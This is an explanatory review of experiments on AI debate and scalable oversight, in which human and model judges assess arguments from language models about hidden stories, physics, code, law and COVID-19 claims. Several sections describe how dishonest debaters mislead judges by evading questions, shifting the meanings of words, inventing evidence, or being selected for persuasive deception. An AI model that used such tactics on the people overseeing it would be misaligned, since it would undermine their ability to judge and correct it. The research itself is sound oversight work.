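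Michael and colleagues concluded that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. The results in the table fit this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human condition. The mix of participants also changed, because consultancy was introduced in June 2023 and the GPT-4 debaters in July, after months of human debates. Other researchers later found much stronger support for the claim by deliberately varying debater skill.

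They also examined every wrong verdict from the sessions with people, about 25 in debates and 25 in consultancies, allowing several causes for each. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in the debate errors (46%) was that the honest debater left out important evidence. In 38% of the debate errors the judges missed a clear argument from the honest side, in 29% their own intuition misled them, and in 25% they stopped after a single round, before anyone could rebut a lie. A rule change alone, such as requiring a second round, would fix some of these failures.

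### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-story design in 2024 with language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides for three rounds. The researchers capped each transcript at 900 words and gave a lone consultant twice as many words per turn as a debater, so the judge read the same amount either way. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements about 47 questions.

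A model judge, as capable as the debaters but without the story, went through the same protocols.

| | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 60% | 48% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Accuracy after debate | 88% | 76% |
| Gain from consultancy | 18 points | 6 points |
| Gain from debate | 28 points | 28 points |
| Errors removed by debate | 70% | 54% |

People and the model gained the same number of points from debate, although people removed a larger share of their errors. People gained three times as many points as the model from consultancy. One likely reason is that the model agreed with consultants too often. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that GPT-4-Turbo sided with its consultant 72% of the time before they retrained it as a judge, although the consultant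 was right only half the time.

Khan and colleagues measured the human figure of 60% in a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the 28-point gain compares two question sets, and a few easily guessed questions among the 24 could shift the figure by several points. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the 47 questions of the main test. In earlier rounds of testing, the experimenters varied the prompts, models and word limits, and debate beat consultancy every time they compared the two. Accuracy after debates that judges read without taking part ranged from 86% to 92%.

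In Khan and colleagues' study, some judges could question the debaters after each round, while others only read a finished transcript. The two groups were equally accurate, which surprised the researchers because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Accuracy fell when a model judge asked the questions. Michael and colleagues, who found a benefit from debate where Parrish and colleagues did not, suggested three reasons for the difference: their judges could ask questions, their debates had no fixed length, and their judges could not see the story. Khan's debates had a fixed length and helped judges even without questions, so the hidden story is the most plausible of the three. This is an inference from comparing studies, since no one has varied these features one at a time with human judges.

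People who judged debates also had a reasonable sense of when they were right. They gave 65% of their verdicts on non-interactive debates with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Khan and colleagues' human judges tended to be underconfident after debates, while the model judge was overconfident under every protocol. Michael's judges were also underconfident, except at the top of the scale. When they reported at least 95% confidence in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

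Pooling several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from averaging out judges' mistakes and how much from averaging out weak performances by the honest debater.

The 161 wrong verdicts hint that the debaters were a larger problem than the judges. In 67% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. Judges' inattention played a part far less often. In consultancies, 74% of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. A more attentive judge might not have helped much there, because an honest adviser with nothing to hide can look the same as a dishonest one who is hiding something.

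### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' skill without training new models. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N versions of its argument and a second model, which like the judge cannot see the story, picks the one it rates most persuasive. In the strongest human-judged condition, N was 16. They also had a model criticise each argument so that the debater could rewrite it, but this helped less. Neither method uses the answer key, so a developer could apply both to questions nobody can answer.

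They made 20 debaters in this way from several models and ran a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Debaters did better when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. They measured the judge's accuracy by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and found that accuracy rose with the debaters' strength. Accuracy fell with stronger consultants because selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

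This is the main empirical support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence about optimal play. Their models had been trained to be honest, and sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer. A consultant that starts out lying badly has a lot of room to improve, which may be why optimisation helped the wrong side so much. Nobody knows what the debate result would be for a model skilled at deception. The relationship between skill and accuracy was also weaker when a model other than the judge selected the arguments.

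Three models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, judged the same debates. All three became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater strength, so in this experiment stronger debaters did not make up for a weaker judge.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly when debates ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. A longer debate contains more evidence but also gives the dishonest debater more chances to confuse the judge, and for the weaker judge the added confusion seems to have outweighed the added evidence.

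On 400 questions, better judges were clearly more accurate under debate but hardly more accurate under consultancy, so debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for the best judge. A capable judge who hears both sides can compare them, but extra capability may be of little use when one adviser controls all the evidence.

Judging was also partly trainable. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael's human debates. When they trained it to give only the correct answer, it judged as well as Claude 2.1. Training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse.

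### How much depends on the quotations

In all these experiments, judges could rely on quotations that certainly came from the story. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by having a GPT-4-Turbo judge read debates in three forms. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, least accurate when they could only argue, and in between when they could do both. The researchers still used both in their main experiments, because that is easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

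This ordering agrees with the null results from 2022, where judges with both sides' quotations did slightly better without the arguments, although the two findings come from different kinds of judge and one set of judges could see the story. The 2022 experiments found no benefit partly because their baseline already included both sides' quotations, which help most. In Khan's baselines, unaided judges had no quotations and judges in a consultancy had them from one side only.

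Human judges relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered Khan's questionnaire, 81% said they mostly went by the quotations. QuALITY may suit this way of judging unusually well. *L-Eval* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for models that read long documents, found that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs from the text. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, but their debates still revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

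The amount of quotation can't explain why debate beats consultancy, however. Michael's human consultants quoted more per round than the debaters did and revealed 5.8% of the story, yet their judges were less accurate. In a consultancy, the judge doesn't see the lines that the consultant would prefer not to quote, whereas an opponent in a debate has every reason to quote them.

Khan and colleagues expect debate in other fields to need something like verified quotations, such as trusted sources, experimental data or a simulator. Without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge would have no way of finding out. Even with them, the right answer was hard to prove by quoting in 26% of the wrong verdicts on debates, as with the missing bounty hunters.

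### Later tests

These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the accuracies are a poor guide to what they would achieve. But researchers have since retested the pattern by optimising debaters in other ways.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had retrained on the human verdicts from Michael's and Khan's experiments. Debate training, which didn't use the correct answers, raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. Training consultants to be more persuasive didn't improve it.

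They also added a stronger baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge reads the cases for both answers side by side but neither adviser sees the other's case. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so for these judges most of debate's advantage came from reading both cases, and the rebuttals added less. Double consultancy still didn't improve as the advisers became more persuasive, which matters if the method is to keep working with stronger models.

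Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved debaters by evolving their instructions. In each generation, prompts competed in debates about stories hidden from the judge, the losing half was dropped, and a model wrote variations on the winners. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratings of the resulting prompts correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy on new questions (r = 0.89), but the test used only ten. One family of prompts told debaters to be deceptive, and it overtook the family based on rational argument in the last two of 20 generations. Longer optimisation may therefore favour persuasive but dishonest debaters, although accuracy was still rising when the run ended.

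Both of these follow-ups used model judges, so neither tested the human figures. People have since judged debates in which no story was hidden. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose after debate but not after consultancy, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports better verdicts after debate than after consultancy.

### What a missing document can show about ability

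When every judge starts near 50%, unaided accuracy doesn't distinguish good judges from bad ones. In the two-source model from the previous section, *a* is close to zero for everyone, so a judge's accuracy after a debate depends only on *b*, the evidence taken from the debate. Hidden-text experiments therefore isolate how well someone reads an argument. Khan's figures imply a *b* of about 1.15 for the human judges and 0.7 for the model judge.

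Judges who cannot see the source text start with the same accuracy, so these experiments can't show whether weaker judges gain more from debate. Whichever judge ends up more accurate has necessarily gained more. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo shows that judging skill matters when neither judge knows anything about the question. Testing whether a judge who starts lower catches up requires judges whose accuracy differs before the debate.

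The experiments also test a fairly narrow skill. The judges needed attention, ordinary inference and a sense of when a quotation supports a claim, but not subject knowledge, which is harder to supply by quotation, as the ibuprofen example showed. Michael and colleagues have a related worry about knowledge that doesn't fit into a few quotations, such as the intuition an expert develops after seeing thousands of cases. The judges also had no strong prior beliefs to overcome, since nobody has firm opinions about the motives of characters in an obscure story.

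Khan and colleagues tried debate without an information gap before settling on QuALITY. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting a single model on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The researchers then made the debaters more capable than the judge by having GPT-4 argue and Claude 2 judge. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Claude 2 did no better after reading the debates than when it answered alone.

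They suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments, but the debaters may also have contributed to the result. GPT-4 often gave up when it had to defend a wrong answer to an exam question, and it seemed to know too little to argue persuasively for either side of GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in the same year and also found that debate did not consistently beat direct answering when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

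## Judges who lack the subject knowledge

There is less human evidence on judges who lack subject knowledge than on judges who are not shown a story that the questions are about. Some of it comes from debates about physics and code, and the rest from experiments in which people questioned an AI model about exam questions, law and surgery.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people about questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and weighs the same after melting. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended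 a clearly worse one.

The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because the judge has to reason with unfamiliar concepts. Good questions were hard to find. One about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, caused trouble because videos showed what happens but the debaters couldn't easily explain why. Others turned out to be vague, and while preparing the dishonest side, the team would find a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer.

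At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to Mechanical Turk workers and compare their accuracy with that of the same workers before they had read anything, and with that of judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. Debates still failed too often with better judges who could question the debaters, even when the judges were very smart and motivated and spent about an hour. The team then set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and a target this high is quicker to check than a statistical comparison with a baseline.

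In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters evaded questions and requests. They ignored requests to focus on one point, pretended to misunderstand a question, or complained that it wasn't precise enough to answer. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant, then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and in many debates both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points. Dishonest debaters also did well when they persuaded the judge to break the problem up in a misleading way, so that each claim was true but together they led to the wrong answer.

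Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Both debaters write at the same time, and each makes a case of two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's case. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of their argument, or challenge it. Each later round covers only one of the challenged objections from the round before, until no challenges remain or the debate reaches its maximum depth. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. They also told judges to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so a judge who catches a debater in a lie can decide the case without weighing everything both sides wrote.

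Narrower rounds also had the problem that a short claim about an unfamiliar concept can mean several things. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. When a step was challenged, the dishonest debater used whichever meaning supported it. Explaining this trick properly takes more than 250 characters, and a judge who is unsure what displacement means will struggle to follow.

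The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know how the argument has gone since, so a dishonest debater has to settle on one meaning from the start, which exposes the flaw, or risk giving contradictory answers. Human debaters can't be copied, so one idea was to have teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers the same question after reading only the early part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. In the formal theory, cross-examination extends the questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. In practice, they found it promising in several examples, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it.

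In the prime-counting debate described earlier, the judge needs only arithmetic to check the last step. In the physics debates, the last step contained words like "displacement", and narrowing the debate didn't teach the judge what they meant. In subjects with difficult concepts, judges may therefore need more than the modest ability that complexity theory suggests. The physics judges also faced a harder test than many later judges, because the people trying to mislead them understood the physics well.

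### Non-programmers judging code

The Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU) tried to create a wide gap in expertise by asking people who could not program to judge questions about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots. Judges saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and chose which output the function would produce. One function counts the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". For the input "Hello world", the correct output is 0, and the wrong one was 1. GPT-4 made up the wrong outputs.

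The five judges had already taken part in Khan's experiments. In each pilot, every judge assessed two debates and two consultancies, all drawn from the same four questions. They could use a search engine.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easier | Much harder |
| Model arguing | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct verdicts after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
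| Average probability on the right answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability on the right answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |

Judges did slightly better after consultancy than after debate, but ten verdicts are far too few to establish a difference. Getting 8 correct verdicts out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 45% to 97%.

The researchers dropped the project in this form for another reason. They wanted to imitate a future in which AI systems understand things that no human expert does and can use this to mislead people. In such a setting, a dishonest consultant would often fool the judge, so accuracy after consultancy would be low. Accuracy was 90% to 100%, which meant the models were not exploiting the judges' ignorance. The researchers therefore called the setting invalid and said this was not a negative result for debate.

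The models argued badly for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo stayed vague whatever the prompt. When it defended 1 as the answer to the "Hello world" question, it told the judge that the function followed "a unique, conceptual logic", and the judge cited this evasiveness as a reason to reject the answer. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes changed sides. On harder questions it refused less often, but the model arguing for the right answer also made more mistakes. To make the arguments more concrete, the researchers gave each model a record of the program's values at every step, which another copy of the model had altered where necessary to support the wrong answer. The models still made obvious errors, such as one consultant's claim that 14 is less than 5.

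In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, but only 66% when the consultant argued for it. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern with GPT-4 as the consultant.

Some judges also needed less help than the design assumed. One wrote that they worked through the computation step by step. Others looked for contradictions, which takes care but no programming. Judges rarely used the search engine, and several times searched only for a variable name, which has no meaning outside that function. Good searches would matter against a model that lied better, since it could invent Python rules under which the wrong answer would be right. A commenter on the report of the pilots suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for when checking their claims. Judges could learn to do this without learning to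 program.

### People working with an unreliable chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of Cotra's sandwiching proposal in 2022, without debaters or deliberate lies. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model that often made mistakes and was much weaker than current models. Half the participants answered exam questions from MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other half answered QuALITY questions about stories. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the full text.

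Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it. The researchers left one participant per task out of the published results because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack something that the model has. Working alone, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the other participants and above the model. The researchers acknowledged that leaving them out makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails.

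| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People's accuracy rose by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, which removed 43% and 55% of their errors. They also beat the model's best solo result by about 10 points on each task. The best prompting method for the model alone had it write out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model picked the most promising version.

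Participants described how they had used the chatbot. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its long chains of reasoning or arithmetic. Some asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others asked it whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions to see if the answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and checked them against the story.

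They also became more confident, and on MMLU they became overconfident. Their average confidence there rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When their pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. In some transcripts, people accepted false but plausible claims because they didn't know enough to doubt them.

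The experiment also departed from sandwiching by showing participants the correct answer after each question. This probably didn't inflate the scores much, because accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Bowman and colleagues concluded that sandwiching experiments are workable, but warned against relying on plain conversation to oversee more capable systems.

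### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalyses the transcripts from Bowman's experiment and offers a less encouraging explanation of why people with the chatbot did so well. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. In a replication with a stronger model, for which Bowman and colleagues also supplied the transcripts, the odds were 15% lower per extra message.

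Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This simple strategy would be enough for a person and a model to do better together than either does alone, if they know different things.

A rough calculation, which neither group of researchers made, shows how far the strategy can go. On questions with four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, the unaided accuracy on MMLU. If this person instead accepts the model's answer to every question they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those, the pair will score 43% plus 57% of the remaining 57%, or about 76%. The actual figure was 75%. The close match is partly luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, and good questioning can improve its answers.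 But a pair can outscore both of its members by 18 points even if the person never evaluates anything the model writes.

The transcripts are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. People tend to ask the model more when they find a question hard, and they also get more of those questions wrong, so long conversations would correlate with wrong answers under almost any strategy. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to control how long people talk to the model or how hard each person finds each question.

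On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. They argue that the strategy would have been of little use there because nobody had time to read the story, so nobody already knew the answers. The same rough calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, but people scored 77%. The difference may come from asking for quotations and checking them, which is real evaluation and was possible only because the text was available.

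Deferring to the model adds accuracy as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but people catch the model's errors only on questions they could have answered anyway. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the person knows the answers to 43. If the model's ten errors fall at random, the person catches about four. But a stronger model has probably learned most of what ordinary people know, so its remaining errors will be in specialist subjects. If all ten errors are among the 57 questions that the person can't answer, the person catches none, and the pair scores 90%, the same as the model alone. As models improved, assisted accuracy would keep rising while the person's contribution fell to zero.

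A judge's deference to the model matters most when developers use the judge's verdicts for training. A judge who defers rewards false answers as much as true ones on every question beyond their own knowledge. If a model gave false answers to such questions on purpose, the judge would approve all of them. Scalable oversight is meant for questions the judge knows little about, so a protocol has to be tested on such questions and compared with accepting what the model says.

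### Law, surgery and an artificial language

Recchia and colleagues ran two such tests. They used questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people know. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they started chatting, in effect a one-round debate.

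| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after chatting with the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

People who only chatted did significantly worse than the model alone, while those given both arguments did not differ significantly from it. A participant who accepted the model's direct answer every time would have scored 75%, so people rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones.

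Even so, they did not defer blindly. Each participant faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had simply given the right answer this time. In another 40, or about one in five of all 192 cases, the person had questioned the model and either caught it in a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues expect this method to fail against a competent liar or a model whose false beliefs are consistent with one another. Reading both arguments helped on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The benefit disappears in the overall average because the model was right on three quarters of the questions.

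These participants spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. In the main experiment, which removed both limits, 106 well-paid British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they first estimated the probability of each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a last estimate. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

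Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. For example, on a question about the Lojban for "I could do nothing but cry", it suggested looking up the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, which it had translated as "cry" and "scream".

The suggestions didn't help. People who received them got 73% of the questions right, and people who didn't got 74%. The sample was large enough for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. The other 39 got a bonus for each right answer, and the suggestions made no difference to their scores. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of those suggestions would have pointed a non-expert towards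 the right answer. Experience of law, medicine or constructed languages made no significant difference to the results.

Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong, and their comments suggest why. One person found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. Another could not settle a legal question and "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

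Some of this is reasonable. If a search would sometimes expose a wrong answer, then finding nothing is weak evidence that the answer is right. Someone who starts at 75% and thinks a search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time, and never cast doubt on a right one, should move to about 81% after finding nothing. But they should lose a great deal of confidence when the search does turn something up. Over a set of wrong answers, these losses should outweigh the small gains, so average confidence (measured in log-odds, as in the experiment) should fall, but it rose. People were probably giving too much weight to details that fitted the answer, overestimating their chances of finding a contradiction, or both. For example, a layperson checking whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact may search for 20 minutes, find that both are common drugs, and feel reassured, while a pharmacist would know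 where to look for evidence of the interaction.

The researchers also recruited ten people who saw no AI answer and relied on web searches. They averaged 73%, the same as the people with AI help. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, and its scores varied widely. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of people who had seen GPT-4's answers clustered much more tightly around 74%, close to GPT-4's own 75%. So the AI's answer may have helped the people who were worst at research and held back those who were best.

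A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, similarly found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models scored 0.42 on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, while models alone scored 0.61. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on less structured, open-ended questions.

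Both of Recchia's experiments used lay judges, but neither tested a full debate, so they don't show that debate fails for people without subject knowledge. They set a baseline that debate has yet to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a leading model.

### Critiques, and dividing the work

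A model can point out flaws in an answer instead of arguing for one, and leave the person to decide whether the flaws are real. Saunders and colleagues proposed this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and McAleese and colleagues applied it to code in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024). Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), summarise the 2024 result as mixed. The critic, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

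Later work added further layers of criticism. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argued that judging a critique may be easier than writing one, just as checking an answer is often easier than finding it. They gave 32 graduates, mostly experienced data annotators, mathematics and English exam questions that were too hard for most of them. Participants answered alone, compared two AI answers, or compared two AI critiques of those answers.

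In the tests with the stronger of two AI models, people scored 44% on the mathematics questions working alone, 69% after comparing two AI answers and 70% after comparing two critiques. The AI's answers were right 63% of the time. On the English questions, people scored 34% alone and 67% after comparing answers, while the AI scored 66%. Adding a third layer, critiques of critiques, lowered people's mathematics scores to 66%.

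People gained a lot, but mostly by catching up with the AI. When they compared answers from a weaker AI model, they beat it by 7 points on both subjects. Against the stronger model, their advantage fell to about 5 points in mathematics and 2 in English. This drop would be expected if people contribute less as the model improves, but there were few questions, and each gap amounts to only a handful of them.

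Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe a sandwiching experiment in which non-experts guide an AI model through the design of a website by answering simple multiple-choice questions. In the main results, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated the non-experts, and the method improved the match between the finished plan and what the user wanted by up to 54%. Other people scored some of the finished websites, but only one hired person tried the system, on 10 cases. The plans matched this person's requirements better the longer the interaction went on, but a single participant can't show how well non-experts in general would do.

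The clearest improvement over an AI working alone came from dividing the questions between people and the AI. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had both check 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini. The AI checker was right on 87.7% and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

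On those 280 sentences, the AI's help raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%, when people saw only the search results and quotations it had found. When they also saw its verdict, explanation or confidence, they relied on it too much. This fits the hidden-story experiments, in which quotations helped judges more than arguments did. Once raters had improved through practice, however, evidence alone no longer helped, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer did harm.

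In this arrangement the AI's confidence decides who answers, so people no longer need to know the limits of their own knowledge. The arrangement works only if the AI's confidence is low where it makes mistakes. Jain and colleagues calculated confidence by having the AI rate each sentence 50 times and measuring how often the ratings agreed. A model that gave the same wrong rating every time would appear certain, so nobody would check its answer.

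## Judges with wrong beliefs and exploitable biases

A pharmacist who has never heard of the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen can only guess whether the combination is safe, while one who learned from a faulty textbook that it is harmless will usually answer wrongly. An honest debater only has to supply a fact to help the first pharmacist. Helping the second also requires overturning a false belief, which the opponent can appeal to in every round.

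A misinformed judge needs stronger evidence than an ignorant one to reach the right answer. Suppose a debate contains evidence that triples the odds on the right answer. An ignorant judge goes from 50% to 75%, but a misinformed judge who starts at 20% reaches only 43% and is still more likely to be wrong than right. This comparison may understate the difficulty because it assumes that both judges weigh the evidence equally. In *Confirmation bias*, people grew more confident in an AI's wrong answers as they researched them.

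Some biases, such as a tendency to side with whoever speaks first, don't depend on a false belief about the question. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts biased judgement and limited expertise as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI.

### Believers and sceptics judging claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited judges based on their existing beliefs. They surveyed 650 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 (the "mainstream" group) and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed whether specific claims were true, from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical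 masks, which someone who believes that masks work could still misjudge.

Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The judges could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. The 448 debates and 448 consultancies lasted about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
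| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Everyone | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by almost the same amount for mainstream judges (6.9 points) and sceptics (7.0 points). The researchers report that debate helped mainstream judges most, based on a comparison with consultancy. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, while for sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points, so it isn't evidence that people with better-founded beliefs learn more from debate. It also isn't certain that debate's advantage over consultancy really differs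 between the groups. Each person judged several claims, and in a statistical model that allows for this, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer caused most of the harm to judges' accuracy. When they contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities also trust an adviser who cites journal articles, although the researchers did not test this. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong much less often when an opponent argued the other side, in 8.6% of debate sessions compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

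Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but less so after debate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so after consultancy judges would have scored better by doing that.

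However, this experiment is a fairly mild test of wrong beliefs. Sceptics started only 2 to 4 points behind the mainstream group, which suggests that people's general views of the pandemic had little to do with their answers to these claims. Few of the sceptics were like the misinformed pharmacist, whose belief leads directly to the wrong answer.

The published version of the study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds human judges who assess claims about climate change. Debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. It was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was probably smaller for climate.

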